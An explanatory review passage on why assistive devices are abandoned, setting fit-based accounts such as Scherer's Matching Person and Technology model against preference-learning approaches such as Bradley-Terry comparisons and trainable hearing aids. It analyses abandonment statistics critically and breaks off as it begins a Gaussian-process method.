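# Why personalised assistive systems fail their users and what preference learning misses

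## Assistive devices and how they are adapted to a person

Physically assistive robots help people with bodily tasks such as eating, dressing and fetching things. For example, a robot might fetch a plate from the kitchen counter for a person with paralysis and set it down near their wheelchair. Even if the robot completes the task, the person may dislike how it did so. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user with a spinal cord injury may need the robot to keep a larger distance to protect the wheelchair, and to approach more slowly so that the user feels secure. In the study, ten adults with paralysis watched recorded videos of a wheeled robot with an arm working in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. The settings at issue were how fast the robot moves, how far from the user it stops and how often it announces what it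 is doing. An engineer can change these settings quickly, but finding out which values suit a particular person is harder, and getting permission to change them is often harder too.

Robots are a small fraction of assistive devices, which include any product, from a cane to a robot arm or an app, that helps a disabled or older person do something. The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Assistive technology* (2024) includes wheelchairs, glasses, prosthetic limbs, hearing aids, speech recognition and captioning. According to WHO, more than 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product, and an estimated 3.5 billion will by 2050. Most users have more than one. Many people who need these products go without them. In some low-income countries, as few as 3% have access to the products they need, compared with 90% in some high-income countries. Most of these devices do not learn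 about the person using them, so a wheelchair, for example, changes only when someone adjusts it.

### The people around a device

Assistive devices seldom go straight from the factory to the user. Power wheelchairs are the clearest example because payers have written down the procedure. In the United States the payer is often Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and some disabled people. *Practitioner & DMEPOS Supplier Information on Power Mobility Devices* (2022), a booklet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the steps. A clinician sees the patient, records why a cane, a manual wheelchair or a scooter would not meet the patient's needs, and writes the order. The clinician or the supplier visits the home to check the doorways and floors. A contractor reviews the request before delivery, and without that approval Medicare denies the claim.

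A physical or occupational therapist often carries out a separate evaluation, according to *Clinicians* (2025), a notice from the Medicare contractor CGS. Most power wheelchairs also require input from an assistive technology professional employed by the supplier.

The booklet's criteria concern using the toilet, eating, dressing, grooming and bathing at home. The only criterion about the patient's own view is that the patient has not expressed unwillingness to use the device at home. A patient who cannot operate the wheelchair can still qualify if a caregiver is available and willing to operate it.

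Provision works differently in other places, but it usually involves just as many people. WHO's *Wheelchair provision guidelines* (2023) divide the work into referral, clinical, technical, training, management and procurement roles. A team usually shares these roles, though one person may sometimes combine them. At outreach clinics the guidelines describe in New Zealand, the family, equipment suppliers and seating technicians may all be present when the user's goals are discussed. The guidelines also list the disempowerment of wheelchair users as a barrier to access. UN News' *Assistive technology* reports that around two thirds of people using assistive products paid for them out of pocket, while others had to rely on family and friends.

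The maker of an assistive device can restrict who adjusts it after the sale. Kenney (2023), in *Colorado becomes the first state to open wheelchair repair for users*, describes Bruce Goguen, a 68-year-old man with multiple sclerosis whose new power wheelchair did not run at quite the speeds he wanted. Each adjustment took weeks of waiting and a visit from an authorised technician. On one visit his wife, Robin Bolduc, noticed that the technician was changing the settings with a smartphone app that the maker restricted to authorised users. A new state law on the right to repair wheelchairs gave the couple grounds to demand access, and they have since tuned the chair so that she can jog beside it. A wheelchair vendor had warned legislators that power wheelchairs are too complex for amateurs to repair and that their attempts might harm the user. That worry is serious for some repairs, but less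 so for a small change of walking speed. Testimony before the Maryland General Assembly also describes software locks that stop owners from creating their own settings.

Wheelchairs do not learn, so none of this shows how well a machine can model its user, but assistive robots involve the same kinds of people. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a newer model of the robot in the kitchen videos, now on trial in a New Hampshire apartment. It asks Brian Marquis, who has dementia, whether he wants to exercise, and reminds him to eat lunch or drink water. His wife Brenda, who looks after him and uses a motorised wheelchair herself, wrote to a robotics professor for advice; Brian did not seek out the robot himself. The professor's university laboratory runs the trial with federal money.

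The gap between the person a robot is for and the people who operate it can be even wider in care homes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, observe that older adults are usually the intended beneficiaries but not always the main users of the interface, since staff read the alerts and interpret the sensor data. In private homes, the family often sets up the system. Managers, vendors and regulators shape what the system may do. These groups can want different things. A clinician may ask for detailed monitoring data while a resident wants strict limits on recording, and staff may welcome automation that saves time while relatives would prefer human contact.

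### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

Engineers and advertisers use "personalised" for anything from a choice of colours to a machine that learns about its owner. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change in a robot's behaviour by who starts the change, how it happens and how far it reaches.

In customisation, the user initiates the change and specifies it directly, for example by choosing a voice, a speed or a number of notifications. It usually covers a fixed set of settings, which stay the same until somebody changes them. Goguen and Bolduc were customising when they used the app. Andriella and colleagues note that people other than the main user may do the configuring, and that it takes effort and disadvantages people who lack technical skill, time or confidence. However, the user knows what has changed and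 why.

A robot adapts when it changes its own behaviour in response to its surroundings, the situation or its internal state. For example, it can lower its voice in a noisy room without any record of who is listening. When designers train such behaviour on data from many people, it suits a general class of users. A plate-carrying robot that adapts by slowing down near any wheelchair would do so even for a user who found the slowness exasperating.

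Personalisation also starts with the system, but it draws on a user model, a lasting representation of one person's preferences, habits, abilities or needs that the system updates as the two interact. For example, a robot personalises its behaviour when it slows down because it has inferred that its user dislikes a fast approach. A trainable hearing aid does so when it learns preferred settings from the wearer's adjustments. Andriella and colleagues see ethical difficulties in the fact that these changes can happen without an explicit request, since the user may not know what the system has inferred or may have had no say in it.

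Andriella and colleagues present the three as regions on a continuum, and real systems do span more than one. In Shankar and colleagues' system, the user watches the robot and then reacts in ordinary words, for instance by saying that it came too fast and was frightening. A language model turns the reaction into rules for the robot's speed and distance. The user supplies the complaint, as in customisation, and the system infers what it implies, as in personalisation. A system that starts its own changes may still be supervised. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026), on robots in dementia care, holds that personalisation in real care settings often needs structured oversight from caregivers or clinicians. A caregiver or clinician who gives the feedback or makes the decision in the user's place acts as a proxy.

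### Preference learning

To personalise anything, a system needs a way to find out what its user wants. Preference learning estimates this from the user's choices, ratings, corrections or words. In one common version, called pairwise comparison, the user sees two options and picks the one they prefer. People often find this far easier than scoring each option out of ten consistently.

The method assumes that each option has a reward, a single number that is higher the more the user likes the option. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people receiving an object from a robot, one of whom wants it as quickly as possible while the other prefers cautious movements. The two have different reward functions, or rules for scoring each thing the robot might do. Nobody can observe these scores, so the robot has to infer each person's reward function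 from what they choose.

The link between hidden rewards and visible choices is usually the Bradley-Terry rule, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If option A has reward rA and option B has reward rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. Let A be a slow approach that stops well short of the wheelchair and B the robot's default approach, and suppose that their rewards for the user are 1 and 0. Then exp(1) is about 2.72, exp(0) is 1, and the probability that the user picks A is 2.72 divided by 3.72, or about 73%. In the other 27% of cases the user picks B despite liking A better. The rule thus leaves room for hesitation and slips; roboticists call such a user "noisily rational". Only the gap between the rewards matters. Rewards of 5 and 4 also give 73%, equal rewards give 50%, and a gap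 of 2 gives 88%.

A learning system works backwards from the user's answers to the rewards that make those answers most probable. If a user chose A over B in 73 out of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the gap between the two rewards would be the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Few users will answer the same question a hundred times, and Dennler and colleagues instead have the robot keep a belief about the rewards and revise it after every answer. If the robot starts with equal probabilities that A's reward is higher by 1 and that B's is higher by 1, one answer in favour of A raises the probability that A's is higher from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. An answer in favour of B then lowers it to 73%.

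A robot can still carry a plate in far more ways than anyone could compare, so Dennler and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum of features of the robot's movement, such as its smallest distance from an obstacle, and estimate the weights. A user's answer about one approach to the wheelchair then also helps the robot predict the user's preferences among approaches they have never seen.

### What the rule takes for granted

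The arithmetic is simple because the rule assumes a good deal about the person answering, first of all that the reward is stable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds that existing techniques model a person's preferences with a single, static reward function. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), developers usually fit the reward to a fixed set of answers and then hold it constant. The answers a user gave in the first week with the robot therefore still determine its speed months later, even if the user's body or nerves have changed.

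The answers must also be consistent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the conditions: preferences do not form cycles, a single number captures them, only differences between rewards affect the choice, and each comparison is independent of the others. If the user picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, then under the rule they must pick A over C 88% of the time, because the gaps add up. Real people's choices need not fit this pattern. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A user might choose A over B for its speed, B over C for its distance and C over A for its quietness, and no set of three numbers can reproduce those choices.

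Shankar and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. A system that adds one score for speed to another for silence would recommend the fast, silent robot, because it can't represent this dislike. Scoring each combination separately could solve the problem.

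Finally, the person must be able and free to answer. The equation has no term for fatigue, yet *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, notes that real comparison data also reflect fatigue, ambiguity, and people's instructions and expertise. Shankar and colleagues admitted only participants who could watch videos and give feedback by speech, text or another accessible method. This is reasonable for a study, but many possible users of such robots could not meet that condition. People who can answer may still not be free to say what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises most methods for treating preferences as independent of other people and of social norms. Someone who depends on a carer for the rest of the day may well choose the setting that gives the carer least trouble, and the robot will record that choice as an ordinary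 preference.

Learning continues even when these assumptions are violated. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fitting procedure then finds the closest approximation that the rule can express, giving more weight to pairs that came up more often. The robot ends up with a score for every approach to the wheelchair, whether or not such scores can represent the user's wishes.

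### Why people give devices up

Abandonment means that a person stops using a device they have obtained, for whatever reason. It has three main explanations. The oldest is that the device does not suit the person's abilities, aims, surroundings or habits. A WHO policy brief connects this poor fit with substandard products and inappropriate provision. The second, which many roboticists would add, is that the device has learned too little about the individual. They would say that a machine able to infer what each user wants could correct the mismatch itself. The third is unequal power. Clinicians, payers, carers and makers decide what the user receives and what the user may alter, so a device can fail someone who knew all along what was wrong with it.

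## The case that devices are abandoned because they do not fit

Rehabilitation researchers usually explain abandonment as a mismatch between a person and a device. Some mismatches are physical. As Petrie, Carmien and Lewis point out in *Assistive Technology Abandonment* (2018), people may well give up a hearing aid, a wheelchair or a joystick that becomes uncomfortable over a long day, even if it meets their needs in every other way. A comfortable device may also fail because it does not let them do what they wanted it for.

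The strongest version of the argument is that a device's usefulness depends on who uses it, what they do with it and where, so whoever chooses it has to know all three. Without that knowledge they will often choose wrongly, and the mistake becomes clear once the person gets the device home. Even a good choice goes out of date, because people's bodies, homes and jobs change while most devices do not. The remedy is to assess people more carefully and to keep doing so. Clinicians could do that with the canes, wheelchairs and hearing aids already on sale, without waiting for a machine that learns.

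### What Phillips and Zhao found

Much of the evidence goes back to a 1993 study by Phillips and Zhao. *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment* reports their survey of 227 adults with various disabilities, which covered how they had chosen and obtained their devices, how well the devices performed and whether they used them. Respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of the devices. They abandoned mobility aids more often than other kinds, and abandonment was highest in the first year and after five years of use.

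Phillips and Zhao found that people were more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion when selecting it, if they had obtained it easily, if it performed poorly, or if their needs or priorities had changed. According to Petrie and colleagues, a change in needs had the strongest association with abandonment of these four factors.

If people abandon devices because they fit poorly, we would expect poor performance and changed needs to be on this list. We would also expect to see ignoring the user's opinion, because the user knows better than anyone which doorways are narrow and which chores matter. The link between easy procurement and abandonment is more surprising, but a plausible explanation is that nobody had assessed the person properly before handing over the device. If so, the long Medicare procedure for power wheelchairs has some merit, although its criteria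 leave out almost everything the patient might want from the chair.

The timing of abandonment is also consistent with poor fit. A device that never suited its owner would usually be abandoned within months, while one that suited at first would stay in use until the owner's condition, home or work changed. But a five-year-old wheelchair may just be worn out, and people looking back over several years can't always separate wear from a change in their own needs. Memory may also distort their other answers, since someone who has given up on a device may be more likely to recall that nobody listened to them in the clinic. The four factors are associations in a single survey, which don't by themselves show that changing any one of them would keep devices in use.

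### Matching Person and Technology

Rehabilitation psychologist Marcia Scherer's Matching Person and Technology model is the best-known attempt to turn the idea of fit into a procedure. *Background expertise*, a web page about her work, traces the model to her 1986 dissertation research. The model groups the differences between users and non-users into three areas: the person, the surroundings (the "milieu") and the technology.

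Martinez and Scherer, in *Matching Person & Technology (MPT) Model for Technology Selection*, list signs of a good and a poor match for the person, their surroundings and the device. A well-matched person is comfortable with the device, has the skills to use it and sees a gap between their present situation and the one they want. Their family supports them, and somebody nearby can help with repairs. The device is safe and reliable and doesn't cause pain or fatigue. In a poor match, the person may be embarrassed to use the device, the workplace may make it awkward to use, or the device may need a lot of setting up. A change in the person's priorities or needs is also a sign of a poor match.

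Martinez and Scherer describe how the model works in a clinic at the University of Rochester for people with mild to moderate cognitive impairments. Among patients who need a memory aid, a smartphone suits some, while others do better with paper. An occupational therapist uses a questionnaire to compare products and record how much benefit the patient expects from them, then uses it again at follow-up to find out whether the patient got that benefit. The model compares patients with their earlier selves rather than with other patients, and it measures progress towards goals that the patients have chosen and ranked by importance.

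The second use of the questionnaire matters as much as the first because people's needs change. Petrie and colleagues quote Scherer and Galvin on the myth that "a user's assistive technology requirements need to be assessed just once", and distinguish permanent, temporary and fluctuating changes in need. Macular degeneration permanently worsens sight. A tremor in Parkinson's disease may increase until a doctor alters the medication. A person with dyslexia may spell worse when tired and recover after sleep. A yearly appointment could catch the loss of sight, but it would probably miss the tremor and could do nothing about the tiredness. Gabbert (2017), in *Assistive Technology Outpacing Disease Progression*, uses a long-running case study to argue that assessment should be continuous. For fluctuating needs, that would mean assessing people several times a day, which no clinic can offer. The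 device itself would have to be easy to adjust, and Petrie and colleagues report that people often abandon devices whose settings are hard to change.

Surveys of people who own unused devices lend the model some support. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* (Ro, An and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 South Korean national survey in which people with disabilities caused by brain lesions explained why they did not use a device they owned. The most common reason, given by 39.9%, was that the device was not suitable for them. Another 23.1% said that their surroundings made it hard to use, and 22.5% that their body had changed since they got it. All three reasons describe poor fit, and the last two match the model's claims about surroundings and changing needs. However, a manufacturer or clinician could not tell from these answers what to do, because "not suitable" could refer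 to anything from the size of a handle to the whole idea of the device.

### Can the model predict who will stop?

Martinez and Scherer write that using the model has been proven to increase both technology use and goal achievement. However, according to *A New Conceptual Model for Assistive Technology Outcomes Research and Practice*, many models had appeared in the field but none had been shown to predict whether people would use their devices. Saia, Sax and Ruffner (2026) report survey trends that they take as support for Scherer's model, though their listed affiliations include the Institute for Matching Person and Technology, of which she is the founding president.

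A Spanish study, *Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment* (Jiménez Arberas, Pousada García and Ordoñez Fernández, 2026), tested one of the model's own questionnaires more directly. It included 80 people with mobility aids, 14 of whom had stopped or interrupted their use. The questionnaire has 66 items on abilities, priorities, personality and views of the device. Only three of the study's variables correlated with stopping: hoping to go to school or work, often feeling frustrated or overwhelmed, and often feeling angry. With 66 items and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three correlations. When the researchers compared users with non-users, they found no significant difference on any item they analysed.

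Jiménez Arberas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the questionnaire shows potential for spotting people at risk of non-use. They rely on strong correlations between items among the people who had stopped using their devices. For instance, those who felt safe using the device also tended to think that it improved their lives. But these correlations cannot show who will stop, since the same answers might go together among people who continue. The study is not a refutation either, because fourteen non-users are too few to reveal anything but a large difference.

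A more basic difficulty is that the model's definition of a poor match is very broad. Martinez and Scherer's list includes a device that is too expensive, late repairs, other people's unrealistic expectations, and a person who does not want the device or prefers something else. It is hard to think of a case of abandonment that would not fall under one of these. That makes the list a sensible check before a clinician orders a wheelchair, but it also means that the model can account for any abandonment after the event. Petrie and colleagues note that, in practice, the only evidence that a clinician chose correctly is often that the person has not given the device up. If a good match is judged by continued use, it cannot also explain that use. The model would have to predict who will stop, and the Spanish study gives no sign that it can.

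The narrower claims are easier to defend. One is that people give up devices because their needs change. Researchers can check this without deciding what counts as a match in general, and both Phillips and Zhao's survey and the Korean answers support it.

### What the rates count

Published rates of device abandonment range from a few per cent to more than three quarters, partly because studies count different things. A study may count people or devices. It may include only people who stopped using a device, or everyone who does not use it, including those who never did. This wider category is usually called non-use.

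Hearing aids have the most data. Marcos-Alonso, Almeida-Ayerve and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Impacting the Use or Rejection of Hearing Aids*, combined 21 studies covering 12,696 people and concluded that 38% of patients do not use their hearing aids. They meant this figure to include both people who had kept an aid without using it and people who had returned it. They set no common follow-up period and counted anyone who used an aid at all as a user.

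The individual studies range from 6% to 70%, and both ends of the range measure something other than abandonment as most people would understand it. The 6% comes from a study of why people returned their aids, so it leaves out aids lying in drawers. The 70% comes from a study that compared people who took up hearing aids with people who never did, as Marcos-Alonso and colleagues acknowledge. The two largest studies, both of older Americans, have rates of 69% and 67%. These are so far above most of the clinic figures that they too may include people who never owned an aid. (The review's table prints the second as 33%, but 1,095 non-users out of 1,636 people is 67%.)

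The reported rate of non-use also depends on how many hours of wear count as use. The review's introduction gives a non-use rate of 10% for a study at a hospital in Surrey, England, but its table gives 28% for the same study. The two figures probably use different cutoffs, since the Surrey researchers had grouped their patients by how many hours a day they wore their aids.

Even with the definitions settled, the average would depend on how it was calculated. Adding up the people in the table gives about 6,400 non-users out of 12,700, which is 50% rather than 38%. Marcos-Alonso and colleagues used a standard method that gives studies more equal weight when their results disagree strongly. They attribute 99% of the variation between these studies to real differences rather than chance, so a study of 22 people had almost as much influence on the average as one of 5,146. Neither 38% nor 50% describes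 any actual group of patients. They warn against applying the average to particular groups and rate the quality of the evidence as low.

A single clinic with a fixed follow-up period avoids some of these problems. *Results of hearing aids use dispensed by a publicly-funded health service* (Iwahashi, Jardim and Bento, 2015) reports on adults in São Paulo who had received their first pair of hearing aids a year earlier. Of the 200 who came for an appointment, 26 wore neither aid, a non-use rate of 13%. But the researchers had selected 376 people, and 176 did not take part. Some could not be reached by telephone or were too ill to come, and others had returned their aids or died. If all the missing people had still been wearing their aids, the rate would have been 7%, and if none had, 54%. The true rate is probably above 13%, because people who have returned their aids no longer use them and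 people who have lost interest are less likely to turn up.

All but one of the 200 people who came to the clinic needed some kind of help. Of the 47 who wore only one aid or none, 12 gave uncomfortable sound as the main reason, seven had trouble handling the aids, six noticed little benefit and two could not afford more batteries. Iwahashi and colleagues think that regular follow-up appointments could have solved most of these problems, though only 68% of the patients had attended any in the first year. This is good evidence that one assessment is not enough. It also shows that wearers can put up with poor fit, since some were still using aids with faulty earmoulds or flat batteries. Many thought it was enough to use the aids just as they had received them.

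The abandonment rate often given for low-vision devices is 17% after three months. *From abandonment to adoption* (Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo, 2026) takes this figure from a 2018 study by Gobeille and colleagues of devices such as magnifiers and filters from a low-vision clinic. It is a share of devices rather than people, and most eye conditions change little in three months. Comparing it with Phillips and Zhao's 29.3% cannot show that abandonment has fallen, because their figure covers devices that people had owned for years.

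An Italian survey found a similar figure for people. *How much does abandonment of assistive technology cost Italy's national health service?*, by Federici, Meloni and Borsci, puts abandonment at 17.9%. It applies that rate to the €18.8 million that a local health authority spent on devices in 2013 and estimates a loss of about €3.4 million, assuming that the abandoned devices cost as much as the average one. Ro and colleagues add that the survey covered 749 people, that the 17.9% had given up their device within seven months of receiving it, and that 40% of this group had never used it. About 11% of those surveyed had therefore tried a device and then stopped.

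| Figure | What it counts | Sample | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.3% (Phillips and Zhao) | Devices that their owners had completely abandoned | Devices of 227 adults with various disabilities | No single follow-up point |
| 38% (Marcos-Alonso and colleagues) | People who returned or did not use hearing aids; some never had any | 12,696 people in 21 studies | Varies by study |
| 13% (Iwahashi and colleagues) | People wearing neither of their two hearing aids | 200 of 376 first-time users in São Paulo | One year |
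| 17% (Gobeille and colleagues, in Barak Ventura and colleagues) | Low-vision devices out of use | Devices from a low-vision clinic | Three months |
| 17.9% (Federici and colleagues) | People not using a device, including those who never had | 749 users of the Italian health service | Given up within seven months of receipt |

Self-description alone does not establish who is a non-user. Ritter, Barker and Scharp (2020), in *Using attribution theory to explore the reasons adults with hearing loss*, recruited 20 American adults who called themselves non-users. Ten had never worn hearing aids except in a trial. Of the other ten, one reported wearing them during all waking hours and two during most waking hours, although the question also covered past use. The 20 participants' reasons went well beyond fit, and included cost, distrust of professionals and the feeling that they did not need hearing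 aids, as well as discomfort. Non-use can also be a deliberate choice, and a rate of non-use does not distinguish this from failure.

### The origins of "78%" and "one third"

Articles on assistive devices often state that people abandon up to 78% of hearing aids. Petrie and colleagues cite a 1999 conference paper by Martin and McCormack and the 1996 edition of Scherer's book *Living in the State of Stuck* for this figure. *Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices and Other Technologies* repeats the figure. Barak Ventura and colleagues call it a contemporary rate, but their source is the 2005 edition of Scherer's book. Neither Petrie's group nor Barak Ventura's mentions how many people the figure covers, what counted as abandonment or how long anyone had owned the aids.

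"Up to" means that 78% was the highest figure someone had found, so it is a poor guide to hearing aids in general. It is higher than the rate in any of the 21 studies that Marcos-Alonso and colleagues combined, even the one that included people who never took up an aid. Some group of patients in the 1990s may have given up 78% of their aids, but without knowing who they were, we can't assume the figure describes hearing-aid wearers today.

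The claim that people abandon about a third of their devices has a better source. Ro and colleagues give roughly 30% as the international figure, and Barak Ventura and colleagues give 29%, citing Phillips and Zhao. "One third" is most likely rounded up from the 29.3% in Phillips and Zhao's 1993 survey of 227 adults. That figure is a sound description of what those adults had done with their devices, but it is not the share of people who give up a device or the chance that a given device will be out of use within a year. The survey also predates smartphones and most of today's digital hearing aids.

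### Devices made for one person

The limited evidence does not show that devices made for a single person last better, as they should if poor fit were mainly a result of mass production. *Pediatric assistive technology abandonment study*, a report by the medical education site Omnicuris, gives a 37% abandonment rate among 27 children and young adults with customised devices. Its source is a paper by Swisa and colleagues, published in *Disability and Rehabilitation: Assistive Technology* in March 2026. "Customised" here means that someone tailored the device to the child, whereas elsewhere in this field it means that the user changed the device's settings.

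If the 37% refers to people, it represents 10 of the 27. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 56%, so the figure cannot show that customised devices do worse than ordinary ones. According to Omnicuris, satisfaction and improved quality of life were the strongest predictors of continued use, which is not surprising, since a family that finds a device useless is unlikely to be satisfied with it. It is more useful to know that many children gave up their devices within the first year, mostly because the devices did not fit properly or did not meet their daily needs.

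Hoffman and Ault reached a similar conclusion in an older study, *A Retrospective Study of the Use and Abandonment of Assistive Devices*, which followed up 15 devices that engineering students had built for children and young adults. The users had abandoned them for much the same reasons as people abandon devices from other sources. Building a device for one person evidently does not guarantee that the builder understands what that person needs, and a child will soon outgrow even a device that fits perfectly. A system that learns about its user would face both problems, although it could keep adjusting after delivery.

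### Why one rate misleads

A high abandonment rate can be a good sign, because people also give up devices when they recover. Ro and colleagues interviewed ten South Korean adults, who had had strokes about 14 years earlier on average, about the devices they had used and given up. Five had used walkers, and all five had stopped. The only recorded reason was that their walking had improved.

Ro and colleagues propose the term "discontinuation" for when people stop using a device because they no longer need it, and "abandonment" for when they stop because it does not suit them or their surroundings. Four of six people with ankle-foot orthoses, braces that hold the foot and ankle in position, had stopped wearing them, mainly because the braces could not adapt to changes in the affected limb. These people might still have benefited from a brace that fitted, which would make this abandonment rather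 than discontinuation.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether people gave up a device because they recovered or because it did not fit. In a study by Ro and colleagues, eight of ten people had given up a manual wheelchair, for reasons that included recovery, cost, bulk and replacement by another device. The researchers interviewed each person twice at home but could not always tell which reason had mattered, because people were remembering events from many years before, sometimes with a carer's help. A telephone survey that records only whether someone still uses a device has little chance of identifying the reason.

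Studies also differ on whether replacing a device counts as abandoning it. Petrie and colleagues report that smartphone apps have replaced the dedicated devices blind people used to buy to identify the colour of their clothes. They call this a "good" type of abandonment and leave it aside. Barak Ventura and colleagues define abandonment as either non-use or replacement by a different type of device, so someone who switched to an app would count as having abandoned the colour detector. Pooling both kinds of study therefore combines people who gave up with people who found something better.

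Raw totals are no easier to interpret. Riemer-Reiss and Wacker, in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, report that 53 students had abandoned 51 devices between them. The students may have owned many more devices than that, so these totals don't give an abandonment rate. Mobility aids were abandoned most often, but they were also the second most common kind in use, so part of the explanation is that there were more of them to abandon.

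A low abandonment rate can hide poor fit. Someone whose only wheelchair hurts their back will probably go on using it. Martinez and Scherer list "No better options currently available" among the signs of a good match. A lack of alternatives is a reasonable predictor of use, but it does not show that the device suits the person. Poor fit may therefore affect many people who never appear in the abandonment figures, like the São Paulo patients with faulty earmoulds.

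To get better figures, researchers would need to record people's reasons close to the time. Petrie and colleagues built a smartphone app that sends users of mobility aids a short questionnaire at seven unpredictable times a day, asking what they were doing, whether they were using the aid, whether they had any problems with it, and about their mood and tiredness. A second app lets users report a problem when it occurs. Each questionnaire takes two minutes or less, so answering all seven could take up to 14 minutes a day. The researchers had piloted both apps but not yet used them in a full field study, so they had no new rates to report. The apps might, however, catch changes from morning to evening that a yearly survey would miss.

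### How little is known about AI-based aids

Almost everything above concerns devices that do not learn. Barak Ventura and colleagues say that the evidence on newer devices, which do learn, is missing. They reviewed research on blind and partially sighted people, many of whom now use smartphone apps that describe images or read text aloud, and found the literature on the abandonment of digital aids particularly scarce. They write that many claims about AI-based aids are still inferences, and that their own concerns "remain hypotheses" until tested. They cite a finding that 87% of people with blindness or low vision are interested in AI assistants, but interest before trying something is weak evidence that people will still use it a year later.

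Barak Ventura and colleagues lack direct evidence on how often people abandon digital aids, so they turn to ordinary apps. They suggest, on what they call anecdotal grounds, that people may abandon digital aids at least as often as hearing aids. *When and Why Adults Abandon Lifestyle Behavior and Mental Health Mobile Apps*, one of the works they cite, reviews 18 studies with 525,824 participants in total, but it covers only people who stopped using lifestyle and mental health apps. A person who tires of counting calories loses much less than a blind person who can no longer read the label on a medicine bottle. The blind person therefore has a stronger reason to keep using an app, but also a stronger reason to give up on one that sometimes misreads the label.

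Some of the known causes of poor fit will surely recur. Barak Ventura and colleagues describe camera glasses whose AI features need a stable internet connection and have trouble with complex or unfamiliar objects in varied light, particularly when the wearer is moving. Many apps come without any training for users. Phillips and Zhao, as well as Scherer, described similar failures of performance and preparation decades ago.

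Unlike a cane or a walker, software can stop fitting its user because the software itself has changed, even if the user has not. In *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults*, a survey respondent said they had stopped using a technology because it had become cumbersome and updates had made it less user-friendly for their needs, and others gave similar reasons. Assessors who repeat an assessment under Scherer's model look mainly for changes in the person and their surroundings, but with software they would also have to check whether the device had changed since they recommended it. This check matters even more for a system that alters its own behaviour as it learns.

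The São Paulo patients give a rough idea of how much such a system could fix. Of the 200 patients, 52 needed the amplification of their aids changed by more than 5 decibels, and 45 needed a smaller change. A trainable hearing aid might have made some of those changes by itself, for at most about half of the patients. It could not have replaced an earmould, removed earwax or shown anyone how to hold a telephone to the aid, which 63 patients needed explained. Iwahashi and colleagues also did not establish that the patients who needed more or less amplification were the ones who had stopped wearing their aids.

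Barak Ventura and colleagues suggest measuring how many people still use an AI-based aid after 30, 90 and 365 days, and analysing the logs that such products already keep. This would give much better information on when people stop using an aid than Phillips and Zhao could collect in 1993. But someone who has recovered and someone who has given up in frustration may leave identical logs, so researchers would still have to ask people why they stopped.

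## The case that systems can learn what each user wants

Many roboticists accept that people give up devices that fit badly, but they doubt that better assessment can solve the problem. People with the same diagnosis want different things from a device, and a clinician sees them only now and then, in a quiet room. A device that learns is used at home and can record its user's reactions to a sound or a movement as they happen.

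Much of the evidence that people differ comes from hearing aids. A clinician sets a new aid by a prescription, a formula that converts the quietest sounds a person can hear at several pitches into an amount of amplification, or gain, at each pitch, so two people with the same hearing test results get the same gain. Yet Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues (2021), in *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound*, report that preferred gain varied by about 15 decibels among 189 adult wearers, even leaving out the extremes. Alamdari, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz (2020), in *Personalization of Hearing Aid Compression by Human-In-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite reports that up to half of wearers prefer settings other than those prescribed. One person's wishes vary too. In an example from Balling and colleagues, a wearer on a bench near a playground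 may want the noise kept out of a conversation, or may need to hear the same noise to keep track of a child.

A clinician can fine-tune a hearing aid's prescription, but has to rely on the wearer's description of the sound. Nielsen (2015), in *Systems for Personalization of Hearing Instruments*, a doctoral thesis written in collaboration with the hearing-aid maker Widex, argues that information is lost twice. The wearer must put a sound into words, which few people have practised, and the clinician must then work out which setting the words refer to. First-time wearers often say nothing, because they assume the professional knows how the aid should sound. But most people can say which of two sounds they prefer.

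Powered prostheses are difficult to personalise partly because adjusting them takes time. *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* (Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues, 2026) cites one approach in which 24 of the 140 settings of a powered knee and ankle had to be adjusted for each user, which took up to five hours.

All this supports learning, as long as the fault lies in the settings. Nielsen cites a survey in which more than 10% of hearing aids ended up in a drawer, but the survey attributed this to clinics skipping parts of the fitting procedure. That finding supports improving clinics as much as building machines that learn.

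### Learning a setting from comparisons

One well-documented method is Bayesian preference learning with a Gaussian process. The system tries to find the setting with the highest hidden score, or reward, in as few questions as possible. The version below follows *Efficient Personalization of Amplification in Hearing Aids via Multiband Bayesian Machine Learning* (Ni, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz, 2024), except that the rule for choosing the next question comes from Nielsen.

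Suppose that only the treble is in question, and that it can be 6 decibels below the prescription, at the prescription, or 6 decibels above it. The system needs a starting assumption, or prior, about the three scores. A Gaussian process treats the scores as points on an unknown curve. Each score has a bell-shaped probability distribution, and settings close to each other tend to have similar scores. The similarity between settings x and x′ is

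k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2λ)

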